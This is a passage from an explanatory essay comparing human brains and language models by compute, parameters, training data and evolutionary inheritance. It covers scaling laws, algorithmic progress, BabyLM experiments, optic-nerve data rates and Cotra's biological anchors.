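Developers know the counts of their own models exactly and can change one count at a time, so AI allows a much cleaner test. The best-known early result showed that more parameters don't always mean greater ability. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, compared two of the company's language models. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so both used around 5 × 10²³ FLOP. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent and Gopher 60 per cent.

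Ranking these two models by parameter count would have put the weaker one first, and by training compute they would have tied. Gopher would have been better if its developers had used the same compute to train a smaller model on more data. Hoffmann and colleagues had trained over 400 smaller models to find the best balance between size and data, and concluded that data should grow in proportion to parameters.

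When developers keep to one method and balance size and data well, ability rises with compute in a fairly regular way. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, set out the usual account. A model's loss is a measure of how badly it predicts text. Leaving aside the part that no model could predict, the loss L falls with training compute C as

L = A × C^(−α)

where A and α are constants for the method. If an answer is T tokens long, and if the model's chance of getting each token right doesn't depend on the others, then the share of correct answers is roughly

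accuracy = e^(−LT)

When errors are rare, this makes the error rate approximately LT, so halving the error rate requires halving the loss, which takes 2^(1/α) times the compute. Fogelson and colleagues estimate this factor at about 90 for models trained like Chinchilla, which corresponds to an α of about 0.15.

So a model that gets 10 per cent of questions wrong would get 5 per cent wrong with 90 times the compute, and 2.5 per cent wrong with 8,100 times. Whether this is slow progress depends on the measure. The exam score rises by 5 points with the first 90-fold increase and by only 2.5 with the second, but the number of questions per mistake doubles each time. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, exam scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, with small gains at the bottom, large ones in the middle and small ones again near 100 per cent. A stretch with little improvement may only mean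 that the test is too hard or too easy.

### How fast methods improve

The constants in these formulas depend on the method used, and methods improve. If a new method reaches the same score with a third of the compute, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. Researchers usually account for this by multiplying a model's physical compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a chosen year. The product, called effective compute, predicts ability much better than physical compute does when the models come from different years.

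Nobody knows the rate of improvement precisely. One common estimate, about 3 times a year, comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They measured how well more than 200 models from 2012 to 2023 predicted standard collections of text, then fitted a formula that separated the effect of larger models and more data from the effect of later methods. They found that the compute needed for a given level of prediction halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

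A later estimate uses test scores instead of text prediction, which is not the same as solving problems. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) puts many models and tests on one scale, so that even models that never took the same test can be compared. It assumes that a model's score on each test follows an S-shaped curve as its general ability rises. Ability on this scale rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of compute, and the compute needed to reach a fixed level falls by a factor of about 6 each year. The range for that factor is 1 to 50, and a factor of 1 would mean no improvement.

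In December 2025, the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave a still higher estimate for what it calls catch-up progress. It estimated that the compute needed to reach an ability some earlier model already had falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Catching up is probably easier than going first, because a developer can train a new model on a stronger one's answers and knows that the goal is possible. The higher rate may therefore be right for followers but too high for the leading models.

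The differences compound quickly. Suppose a certain score takes 10²⁵ FLOP today. If the compute required falls by a factor of 3 each year, the same score will take 10²⁵ ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, after three years. If it falls by a factor of 6 each year, the score will take 10²⁵ ÷ 216, or about 4.6 × 10²² FLOP.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Reduction in compute after three years |
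|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Predicting text | about 3 times | 27 times |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Scores on many tests | about 6 times (1 to 50) | 216 times (1 to 125,000) |
| MIRI team (2025) | Catching up with earlier models | 16 to 60 times | 4,096 to 216,000 times |

The rate determines how long a developer with a fixed amount of compute would have to wait for the 90-fold gain that halves its errors. At 3 times a year, the wait would be about four years, and at 6 times, about two and a half. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of human-level AI assumed much slower progress than any of the central estimates in the table.

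### Ability per parameter

AI models with the same number of parameters have also become more capable over time. Xiao and colleagues measure this in *Densing Law of LLMs* by comparing each new model with a reference series of models of different sizes. If a model with 7 billion parameters scores as well as a reference model with 14 billion would, its "capability density" is 2. They found that the highest density among openly available models doubled about every three and a half months, which is roughly an elevenfold increase per year.

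This doesn't mean that training now takes one-eleventh of the compute. Developers can make a small model more capable by training it on much more text, as DeepMind did with Chinchilla, but that takes more compute per parameter. A small model trained on a larger model's answers also benefits from the larger model's compute, which isn't counted in the small model's total. Some of the gain may also be specific to the popular tests, since developers know them.

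Even with a large discount, the trend makes it hard to say how many parameters a synapse is worth. Suppose a comparison between a brain and the best models of one year had found that, for some task, one synapse did the work of ten parameters. If density rose elevenfold over the next year, the same calculation would then give about one parameter, although synapses had not changed. The trend must have a limit. If a parameter can store only 2 to 3.6 bits of knowledge, as in the memorisation experiments, a model can't keep shrinking without eventually losing facts. Most of the gain in density presumably comes from better use of what the model stores.

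### What more computing does for a finished model

A model's ability can change after training ends, even though its training compute and parameter count are then fixed. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave a language model real software faults to repair. It repaired 15.9 per cent of them with one attempt each, and found a working repair for 56 per cent when allowed 250 attempts at each. The model was the same throughout, and only the inference compute changed, to about 250 times as much.

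In that result, a fault counts as repaired if any attempt worked, so the result depends on an automatic way to recognise a working repair. Extra attempts help much less when nobody can easily check the answers. Models can also use more inference compute by writing out longer reasoning before they answer, which needs no outside check.

Compute used in training and compute used to run a program can partly replace each other. Jones (2021) trained a series of programs to play the board game Hex, varying both the training compute and how far the programs searched ahead during play. For the same playing strength, a program with ten times the training compute needed about a fifteenth of the compute during play. A small program that searches for longer can therefore beat a larger one that moves quickly, so a ranking by training compute alone may not match playing strength.

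Costa (2026) notes in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* that tests with a fixed inference budget can understate what systems can do or change their ranking. The software around a model can have the same effects. A claim that a model of a given size has a given ability is incomplete without the amount of computing the model used to answer.

### Within a family and across families

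Among both animals and AI models, counts predict ability best when the systems compared are built alike. Among primates, more cortical neurons go with greater ability, and brain mass is a fair substitute for the neuron count because primate brains gain neurons almost in proportion to their mass. Among models that one team trains by one method, with the same balance of size and data and the same amount of compute for answering, training compute predicts the loss closely and test scores fairly well. These predictions describe the general trend across such a group, and they can be nearly useless for comparing two models with similar training compute, just as a count is for comparing two people's brains.

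For AI, one can write the relation roughly as

ability ≈ a + b × log(E × C)

where C is physical compute, E is algorithmic efficiency, and a and b depend on the scale used for ability. Within a family, E is constant, so whatever has more compute has more ability. Across families, E differs too, and a system with a hundredth of the compute can be the better one if its E is more than a hundred times as large. Mass and neuron density play similar parts in brains, which is how a macaw can have more forebrain neurons than a macaque. Counting neurons removes that error but leaves whatever makes a neuron in one species more useful than a neuron in another.

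The relation is hard to check across today's leading AI systems. Costa collected 62 systems and looked for an estimate of each one's training compute and for its task time horizon, as published by the research organisation METR. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a system completes with a stated probability. Only seven systems had both figures. Of the 27 closed systems, 19, including all those released in 2026, had no estimate of training compute, and none of the 35 systems with public parameters had a time horizon. A line fitted through the seven would not show whether compute, data or better methods had caused the improvement.

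A brain and a language model differ much more than any two of those systems do. To place a person on the language models' curve, we would need the brain's E, which we can't get by counting neurons, synapses or operations. We could estimate E from how well people do on the same tasks, but then we would already have measured their ability, and the count would add nothing to the ranking.

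## How much does a person learn from, compared with an AI model?

A brain may need its many connections because it has so little to learn from. The amount depends on what one counts, which is usually words. Mordecki's rough guess is 10⁸ to 10⁹ words by adulthood. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that children have heard about 50 million words by the age of five. At that rate of 10 million a year, an 18-year-old would have heard 180 million. Reaching 10⁹ by that age would take 150,000 words a day, or nearly 16 hours of listening at 160 words a minute. Most people are therefore probably near the lower end of Mordecki's range.

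DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, or about 25 trillion words at three words to every four tokens. That is about 140,000 times as many words as the 18-year-old has heard. A person who hears 10 million words a year would need 2.5 million years to hear that many. Smaller models don't necessarily get much less text. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the company trained V4-Flash, which has about a sixth of V4-Pro's parameters, on 32 trillion tokens.

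Even the number of words a model learns from depends on whether machine-generated text counts. A team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence gives an unusually full account of its training data in *K2-Horizon* (2026). It trained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens in the main stage, and four smaller ones on 22 trillion. About 10 trillion tokens of the text were synthetic, meaning that software, usually another language model, generated them. Such text can help a model, for example by spelling out the steps of a solution, but it may contain no new facts about the world. Leaving it out would roughly halve the smaller models' total. That would make little difference to a ratio of 100,000, though counting something other than words could change the ratio completely.

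### What reaches the eye

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has argued that a four-year-old has taken in more data through the eyes than a language model gets from all its training text. He estimates the child's total by multiplying the rate at which the optic nerves can carry data from the eyes to the brain by the time the child has been awake.

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, give figures for the capacity. Each nerve has about a million fibres, strong stimuli can drive them at an average of 50 spikes a second, and each spike carries about 2 bits. A child who is awake for 12 hours a day has had about 6.3 × 10⁷ waking seconds by the age of four. In that time, the two nerves could have carried

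2 × 10⁶ fibres × 50 spikes/s × 2 bits × 6.3 × 10⁷ s ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁶ bits

or about 1,600 terabytes. V4-Pro's training text comes to about 130 terabytes, at four characters per token and one byte per character. By this count, the child has had up to 12 times as much data as the model.

Zheng and Meister focus mainly on a much smaller number, their estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits a second. An advanced typist, for example, types two words a second, each about five characters long. English is so predictable that each new character resolves only about 1 bit of uncertainty, so the typist's rate is 2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits a second. Pressing a key harder or blinking between keystrokes doesn't change the text, so it doesn't count. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) explains that the figure measures how much uncertainty about the outcome of a task a person can remove each second.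 Rates for other tasks range from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to 30–50 for recognising objects.

The table applies these rates to the same four-year-old. Its first row uses Zheng and Meister's figures for cones, the cells that detect light and colour in daylight. Each eye has about 6 million cones, and each cone can transmit about 270 bits a second. The last row also counts V4-Pro's text at 1 bit per character, which reduces it to about 16.5 terabytes.

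| What is counted | Rate | Total by age four | Compared with V4-Pro's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals from the cones of both eyes | 3.2 × 10⁹ bits/s | 25,000 terabytes | about 190 times as much |
| Capacity of both optic nerves | up to 2 × 10⁸ bits/s | up to 1,600 terabytes | up to 12 times as much |
| Choices expressed in behaviour | about 10 bits/s | 80 megabytes | about 200,000 times less |

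The first rate is about 300 million times the last because they describe different stages. The cones produce the raw input. Circuits in the retina compress it at least tenfold before it enters the optic nerve. The brain then selects the very small part that affects what the person does next, and the last row counts only that output. A child looking around a quiet room receives a huge number of bits, but nearly all of them repeat what the child saw a moment earlier.

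None of the three rates measures learning. Zheng and Meister argue that people unconsciously learn only a small amount from sight. Their example is an old experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes and saw only a 40-degree range of angles out of a possible 180. A kitten that learned this perfectly would have gained log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. The brain also doesn't need to learn such patterns separately for each part of the visual field, because they are much the same everywhere.

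This is convincing for edges and colours, but much less so for what children learn about objects, faces and falling cups, which must take far more bits. LeCun's sum has the opposite weakness, because it counts every bit that could reach the brain as if the child could learn from it. Children who are blind from birth learn to talk and reason without any of those bits, so neither requires the visual stream.

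The rate of 10 bits a second may help explain why a language model knows more facts than any person. At that rate, a person would need 44 years without sleep to take in the 14 billion bits that Allen-Zhu and Li's 7-billion-parameter model could store. This slow intake, rather than the capacity of their synapses, may be why people don't know most of Wikipedia.

### A child's ration of words

To test how much data a learner needs, which counting bits doesn't show, researchers can give a model only as many words as a child hears. BabyLM, a yearly challenge that began in 2023, sets limits of 10 million and 100 million words, roughly what a child hears in one year and in ten. The 2026 round kept both limits and added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). Since 2025, entrants have been limited to ten passes through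 their text, but they may use as much compute as they like, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026).

The best-known test in the challenge is BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". The model gets a pair right if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Individual people score close to 90 per cent, and their pooled judgments score 96.

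Bazin and colleagues found that the best model on BLiMP was GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, which scored 81 per cent after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million. They also reviewed the 2025 winners, and neither beat it. The 2025 winner with 10 million words was trained to fill in words hidden from the text, with easy words hidden less often as training went on. More data than the challenge allows may not help much, since the organisers of the 2023 round reported that its winners outperformed models trained on trillions of words.

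A model can learn most ordinary grammar from about as many words as a child hears, but it still has trouble with rarer constructions. To turn "the girl who is singing is tired" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front. A learner who moved the first would say "is the girl who singing is tired?" Children learn which one to move, and have adult-like grammar by about age five, but the models that Bazin and colleagues reviewed did not reliably follow the correct rule. GPT-2 models, which are small and of an older design, did little better than chance at forming questions, and did no better with 50 million words than with 10 million. On a wider set of constructions that linguists consider hard to learn from what children hear, a GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65 per cent.

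BabyLM matches childhood less closely than its word limits suggest. Ten passes through 100 million words give a model a billion words of practice, and only 39 per cent of the first round's corpora was realistic for a child, according to *BabyBabelLM* (2025). A third of GPT-BERT's training text came from a collection written by another language model, so GPT-BERT may have benefited indirectly from that model's much larger training set. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026), a paper on predicting how people read, points out that with so little data, a model's behaviour depends mostly on its design and training method. A good score would then show that this design can learn grammar from little text, but not that children learn it in the same way.

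### Through one child's eyes

Vong and colleagues (2024) included sight in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*. They trained a model on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore on his head at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The model learned to match frames of the video with what people were saying at the time. The researchers then gave it a word, such as "ball", and four pictures from the recordings. It chose the right picture about 62 per cent of the time across 22 words. Guessing would score 25 per cent. A model trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet scored about 67 per cent.

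This shows that a general learning method can use a small part of one child's experience to connect some common nouns with objects. But the model did much worse on pictures from outside the recordings, scoring about 35 per cent, and a two-year-old can do far more with a word than pick out a picture.

Long and colleagues (2024) made a larger collection, *The BabyView dataset*, with nearly 500 hours of video from many children. Models trained on it improved with more video, but still did worse than models trained on curated data, especially at visual tasks. Video from a child's view contains many frames of floors, walls and the same few toys. Current methods seem to learn less from these frames than from varied photographs, although children manage to learn from such views.

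### Getting more from scarce text

Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of ability. It matters to developers because the compute they use is growing faster than the supply of text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that each year the text on the web grows by about 3 per cent, while the compute spent on training language models quadruples. A developer who runs out of text can train on it again. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarises earlier work in which up to four passes were nearly as good as new text, after which the gains shrank quickly. With many more passes, the model overfits, which means that it starts to memorise the training text and gets worse at predicting other text (*Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, 2026).

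Kim and colleagues wanted to know how much unlimited compute could get out of 200 million tokens, about as much language as a teenager has heard. With the standard method, larger models eventually overfitted too, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They fixed this by increasing weight decay, which pulls every parameter towards zero during training, so that a parameter stays large only if the data keep supporting it. The best setting for their largest models was about 30 times the usual strength. With it, the loss L fell steadily as the number of parameters N, in billions, went up:

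L = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43

This formula never gives a loss below 3.43, however large the model. Kim and colleagues got a lower loss with an ensemble, in which several models are trained from different random starting points and their predictions are averaged. They estimated that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match an ensemble of unlimited number and size of models. That figure is an extrapolation, but much of the gain doesn't require unlimited models. A single model with 300 million parameters, trained to imitate an ensemble of eight, kept 83 per cent of that ensemble's advantage.

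In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) got larger savings from only 100 million tokens. They trained models with 1.8 billion parameters and saved a copy after every two passes through the text. After each save, they made the training adjustments large again to push the model away from its last state, so that the next copy would differ. Each later copy also learned from the predictions of the one before it. They then combined the copies, giving more weight to those that helped most on a separate sample of text.

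| Experiment | Training text | Estimated saving in data |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, predicting text | 200 million tokens | 5.17 times, at the extrapolated limit |
| Kim and colleagues, further training on mathematics | 4 billion tokens | 17.5 times |
| Mandal and colleagues, predicting text | 100 million tokens | 12.9 times |
| Mandal and colleagues, answering test questions | 100 million tokens | 16 times |

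The multiples aren't directly comparable, because each depends on how good the baseline was. The mathematics result also began with models that already had general training. Mandal and colleagues used less text but went through it 960 times, so their models processed 96 billion tokens to learn what the baseline would learn from about 1.3 billion. Their models were still weak, answering 66 per cent of the questions on three easy tests where guessing would score about a third.

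Later work has improved on the recipe. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) found that adjusting weight decay and other settings to model size and the number of passes cut perplexity by 14 per cent compared with earlier recipes. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (Yang, Miao and Bordelon, 2026) found that averaging several models delays overfitting and can work better than training one larger model.

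It is unclear how much of this would carry over to models as large as V4-Pro. Kim and colleagues predict from their trend lines that the savings persist with more data. But *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that extra compute on a fixed set of text helps less as models get larger and as the text per parameter increases. Both studies used small models, and the largest in *Bridging* had 600 million parameters. Both findings could be right, since a developer can increase text and parameters together, but they make it risky to assume a tenfold saving for a model a thousand times larger.

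### Is the method worse, or is the comparison unfair?

One explanation for the gap is that current learning methods lack something the brain has. If so, a better method should let a model learn much more from the same text alone. The scarce-data experiments partly support this, since fairly simple changes cut the data needed by a factor of 5 to 17. But even if the full reduction applied at every scale, a 140,000-fold gap would still be about 10,000-fold.

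Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, suggests that AI models might be missing the way a brain uses its surplus of connections, which is to make large adjustments on a small, varied set of experiences. On this view, the brain performs badly for a long time and forgets most details, but eventually finds general rules. V4-Pro had about 20 training tokens for each parameter, whereas Mandal and colleagues used 18 parameters for each token. An 18-year-old with 10¹⁴ synapses has more than 500,000 for each word heard, though most of those synapses are presumably used for things other than language. Gwern predicts that models with trillions of parameters would generalise much better if they were trained in this brain-like way for relatively few steps, but rates the idea "unlikely" to be right. The success of larger models with strong weight decay is consistent with the idea, but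 also with less ambitious theories.

The other explanation is that counting only words makes for an unfair comparison, because a child also learns in other ways. A child sees what people are talking about, can handle objects and ask questions, and gets answers and corrections. If these account for the gap, adding them to a model's training should reduce the number of words it needs.

Attempts so far have been disappointing. In the 2024 BabyLM round, no entry in the track that added images beat the organisers' own baseline models. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) suggests that neither conversation nor reinforcement learning inspired by child development is enough. Even the simplest change, replacing encyclopedia text with speech addressed to children, has had mixed results. Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-2 models scored the same on BLiMP whether trained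 on 4.3 million words of conversation with children or of Wikipedia.

Bazin and colleagues conclude that children and language models learn in different ways. Children may start with different expectations, or they may respond to something a transcript lacks, such as whether the speaker is their carer. The failed attempts count against the claim that adding sight or conversation to an existing model would close the gap, but they don't show that children get no help from them. If a model's learning method can't use pointing, for example, showing it someone pointing won't help, and the gap would then come partly from the input and partly from the method. The experiments are also small. Sixty-one hours is less than 1 per cent of the time a child is awake in the first two years, and the camera recorded none of what the child felt or intended. A third possibility is that evolution supplied some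 of what models have to learn from text.

### What a wasteful learner can still do

Sample efficiency has to be compared one ability at a time. The ratio of 140,000 doesn't measure it, because V4-Pro and an 18-year-old haven't reached the same level in the same things. On ordinary grammar, GPT-BERT got most of the way to human performance with 10 million words, a fifth of what a five-year-old has heard. The GPT-2 models had not learned the rule for forming questions after 50 million words, so they are at a disadvantage, but the size of that disadvantage hasn't been measured. No human figure exists for the range of facts in V4-Pro, because nobody has learned them all.

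Developers use 33 trillion tokens because they have that much text and each addition still helps, so the figure doesn't show how much text a model needs. With only a hundredth as much, they would get a worse model, but perhaps not a hundred times worse.

A large gap therefore doesn't show that AI can't reach human-level performance on a task. A model that needs a thousand times as many examples as a person can match that person if its developer has the examples and can afford to train on them. Mordecki says that hardly anyone now disputes that machines can pass Turing's test of conversation. When data are plentiful, as with text and computer code, the gap mainly makes training more expensive. Developers can also create practice material when software can check the answers. In *K2-Horizon*'s later training, for instance, the model carried out tasks such as searching for information and using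 tools, and a program scored the results. Counts of training text don't include this practice.

The gap matters more when examples are scarce and nobody can generate more, as with a rare disease or the way one hospital runs its operating theatres. Even then, a model's inefficiency in training doesn't determine how well it will do once trained. It can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, much as a doctor can learn a new hospital's routines in weeks because of everything they learned before. The useful measure for the hospital is how many more examples the trained model needs, and that can't be worked out from the number of tokens it was trained on.

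## How much of human ability did evolution supply, and can that be counted as training?

The 180 million words that an 18-year-old has heard are a full measure of that person's language training only if the person was born with nothing useful. In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gave the example of a zebra, which runs after its mother a few minutes after it is born. The zebra has had no time to learn this, so its genes must supply most of the ability. If human babies also inherit knowledge, or good rules for learning, counting one lifetime's data leaves out part of what made the adult. A language model's parameters start as random numbers, so it has to get more from its training than a person does.

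One can try to estimate evolution's contribution by counting either the information a baby inherits or the computation evolution did to produce it. The first count gives a very small number and the second an enormous one.

### How much fits in a genome

The human genome is a sequence of about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, so it holds 2 bits, and the whole sequence holds

3 × 10⁹ × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits = 750 megabytes

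or a little more than a compact disc. (Patel's figure of three gigabytes seems to allow a whole byte for each base pair, four times as much as it needs.) Only part of this can concern the brain, because the same genome also guides the growth of every other organ. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) puts the number of protein-coding genes at roughly 20,000 for the entire body.

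Even a genome devoted entirely to the brain could not list the brain's connections. Storing the strengths of 10¹⁴ synapses would take about 59 terabytes, some 79,000 times the size of the genome. Nowinski's list of which neuron connects to which would need at least 900 terabytes, over a million times the size of the genome. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) puts the mismatch at six orders of magnitude or more, which is right if the wiring is included.

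The genome could still contain rules for forming the brain's connections. A rule such as "connect each cell of this type to its nearest neighbours" takes very little space and can specify billions of connections. The genome's size rules out inheriting billions of unrelated details, such as a vocabulary or a street map, but allows a great deal of regular structure. At 2 bits per parameter, the rate at which Allen-Zhu and Li found that language models store knowledge, the genome's 750 megabytes could hold as much knowledge as a model with 3 billion parameters.

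Counting the genome as training would not be enough to explain why people need so little text. At six characters per word, including the space, and 1 bit per character, the 18-year-old has heard about 135 megabytes of language. V4-Pro's training text comes to 16.5 terabytes at the same rate, about 120,000 times as much. Even if the whole genome were about language, which it certainly isn't, adding it would bring the person's total to 885 megabytes, and the model would still have had nearly 19,000 times as much.

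This sum probably understates the genome's contribution, though. The genome holds what selection kept from a vast number of lives, so it is more like a finished model's parameters than the text used to train the model. A few well-chosen bytes could save a learner an enormous amount of experience. The genome's size therefore limits how much a baby can know at birth, but not how much data the inheritance replaces.

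### Squeezing a network through a small code

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador named the mismatch the "genomic bottleneck", and Shuvaev and colleagues (2024), among others, have studied it in artificial networks. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* describes two versions of the method. In the deterministic version, a small "genomic" network generates the connection strengths of a much larger one. This imitates how a growing brain wires itself, where molecules on the surfaces of neurons help determine which cells connect. The small network similarly computes the strength of each connection from labels that identify the two units it joins. In a hypothetical example, a layer that joins 1,000 units to 1,000 others has a million connection strengths. If a small network with 5,000 parameters could generate them all, it would compress the layer 200 times.

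The stochastic version generates a range for each strength, and the computer picks a value from that range at random. This may be closer to biology. *The Genomic Code* (2024) argues that a genome works as a compressed generative model, a set of instructions for producing new examples of a type, each with some chance variation.

In both versions, the large network keeps its innate performance, meaning what it can do before any learning of its own. Compression also makes the network less likely to depend on quirks of particular examples, because the code is too small to store them. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) applies the idea to networks built from repeated modules. A genome needs little extra information to specify a copy of a module, and the copy can later evolve a new use.

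These experiments make it plausible that a short code can encode a working skill, but they don't show how much human skill is inherited this way. A researcher can train a large network first and then look for a short code that reproduces it, whereas natural selection had no finished brain to start from.

A genome might also contribute more by shaping how a child learns than by supplying facts. It takes little genetic information to make a baby attend to faces and voices, and a child who does so will collect useful data for years. People learn reading, algebra and programming from fairly few examples, even though these skills are far too recent for selection to have prepared people for them. This strongly suggests that general learning ability matters. Vision and movement are hundreds of millions of years old, so people are more likely to inherit a lot of specific structure for them.

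### The genome as a parameter count

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra (2020) uses the size of the genome to estimate the compute needed to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She starts from the idea that evolution searched through small genomes that could grow into large brains, a much smaller space than that of all possible large brains. If engineers could search in a similar way, they might need only about as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the genome has bytes, or 7.5 × 10⁸.

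She assumes that the model runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, ten times her central estimate for the brain. She also needs an effective horizon length, which is how much experience the model must process to get one useful signal about its performance. Evolution's signal came roughly once a generation, so she uses a range of 1 to 32 years with an average of about 5 years, or 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds. Her rule for the amount of data is more complicated, but with one such stretch of experience for each parameter, the total is

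10¹⁶ FLOP/s × 1.6 × 10⁸ s × 7.5 × 10⁸ ≈ 1.2 × 10³³ FLOP

which is close to the 10³³ that Scott Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*, gives in his account of her result.

Cotra herself was sceptical of this anchor. The model would do about 13 million FLOP per second for every parameter. Typical networks do between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input, and she expected a human-speed model to process at most ten inputs a second. Nobody knew how to design a model with so few parameters for the amount of computation it did. She also tried the same reasoning on mice, whose genome is about as large as ours. She assumed that a model with 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters, running at 10¹¹ FLOP/s, would need an hour of experience per parameter to learn to pick up new video games quickly. Training it would then have cost about $2.25 million, which many companies could easily have afforded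 in 2020, yet no such model existed. AI systems have since become much better at picking up new tasks, but the leading ones have far more parameters than this, so their success doesn't show that the anchor is right.

Alexander objects that most of the genome has nothing to do with intelligence, and that the Japanese canopy plant has a genome fifty times larger than ours. The first point matters less than it seems to, because Cotra allowed for a 1,000-fold error in either direction. The plant is a more serious problem, because the length of a genome only limits how much information it can hold, and a limit fifty times higher for a plant than for a person can't measure how hard it is to specify a mind.

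### Adding up every nervous system

Cotra's evolution anchor is an estimate of the computation done by all the nervous systems that have ever existed, and it leaves out the genome. The estimate multiplies the time since neurons appeared by the rate of computation across all nervous systems at a typical moment.

The earliest animals with neurons lived about 600 million years ago. That is 1.9 × 10¹⁶ seconds, which she rounds to 10¹⁶. For the computation at a typical moment she uses nematodes, a group of tiny worms. About 10²¹ of them are alive at any time, with a plausible range of 10²⁰ to 10²². The best-studied species has about 7,500 synapses, and she assumes 10⁴ FLOP/s for each worm. So

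10²¹ worms × 10⁴ FLOP/s = 10²⁵ FLOP/s

10²⁵ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ s = 10⁴¹ FLOP

The worms stand in for everything else because there are so many of them. Seven billion people at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each total 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, slightly less than the worms. Before farming there were fewer than 10 million people, whose total would have been less than a thousandth of the worms', and for nearly all of the 600 million years there were no people.

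Later accounts sometimes change the factors. Alexander has 10²⁰ animals at 10⁵ FLOP/s, which gives the same product. Other methods give different totals. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, had counted neurons, and in their version insects dominate. They multiplied 10¹⁹ insects by 10⁵ neurons each, then added an order of magnitude for all other animals, to get 10²⁵ neurons. A very simple simulation of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP/s, and a highly detailed one can take more than a million times as much. They concluded that a computer rerunning a billion years of evolution in one year would need 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. (The low end looks like a slip, since their stated inputs give 10³⁴.)

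In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt (2023) tried to use energy to set an upper limit. They also collected estimates of what it would take to simulate the environments in which animals evolved, a requirement that Cotra's sum leaves out.

| Estimate | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Nervous systems, represented by worms | 10⁴¹ FLOP |
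| Shulman and Bostrom | Nervous systems, mostly insects | 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP |
| Ahuja and Schmidt | Energy from the Sun, converted at the human body's rate | at most 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP |
| Highest estimate that Ahuja and Schmidt list | The whole Earth, molecule by molecule | 10⁶⁰ FLOP |

The energy limit is five times lower than Cotra's estimate of the actual amount. This gap is small compared with others in the table, but it means the "limit" is only a rough one. The last row is almost certainly irrelevant. Shulman and Bostrom think that an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning would work better than a copy of nature, and it would take far less computation.

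DeepSeek used about 10²⁵ FLOP in the main stage of training V4-Pro, by the usual rule of thumb. By Cotra's estimate, evolution used that much every second.

### How much the evolution count can support

The usual argument is that evolution produced human intelligence by blind trial and error, so engineers with the same amount of computation, 10⁴¹ FLOP, ought to be able to do it too. On this view, that figure is a soft upper bound on the computation needed. Cotra put the chance that an AI project using 2020 methods would need more at about 10 per cent, and thought 25 per cent defensible.

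Natural selection is a very inefficient way to produce intelligence, which suggests that the computation truly required is far lower. A cleverer animal may still leave fewer offspring if its brain uses too much energy or takes too long to mature. Much of selection also goes into other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, and mutations that have always been lethal keep recurring. Cotra adds that the size of a population depends on how many animals the environment can feed, not on how many a search for intelligence needs. Her best evidence is AlphaStar, a program that learned to play the video game StarCraft with about 10²³ FLOP. That is less than one second's worth of evolution's computation, yet AlphaStar's play was well beyond anything the earliest animals with neurons could do.

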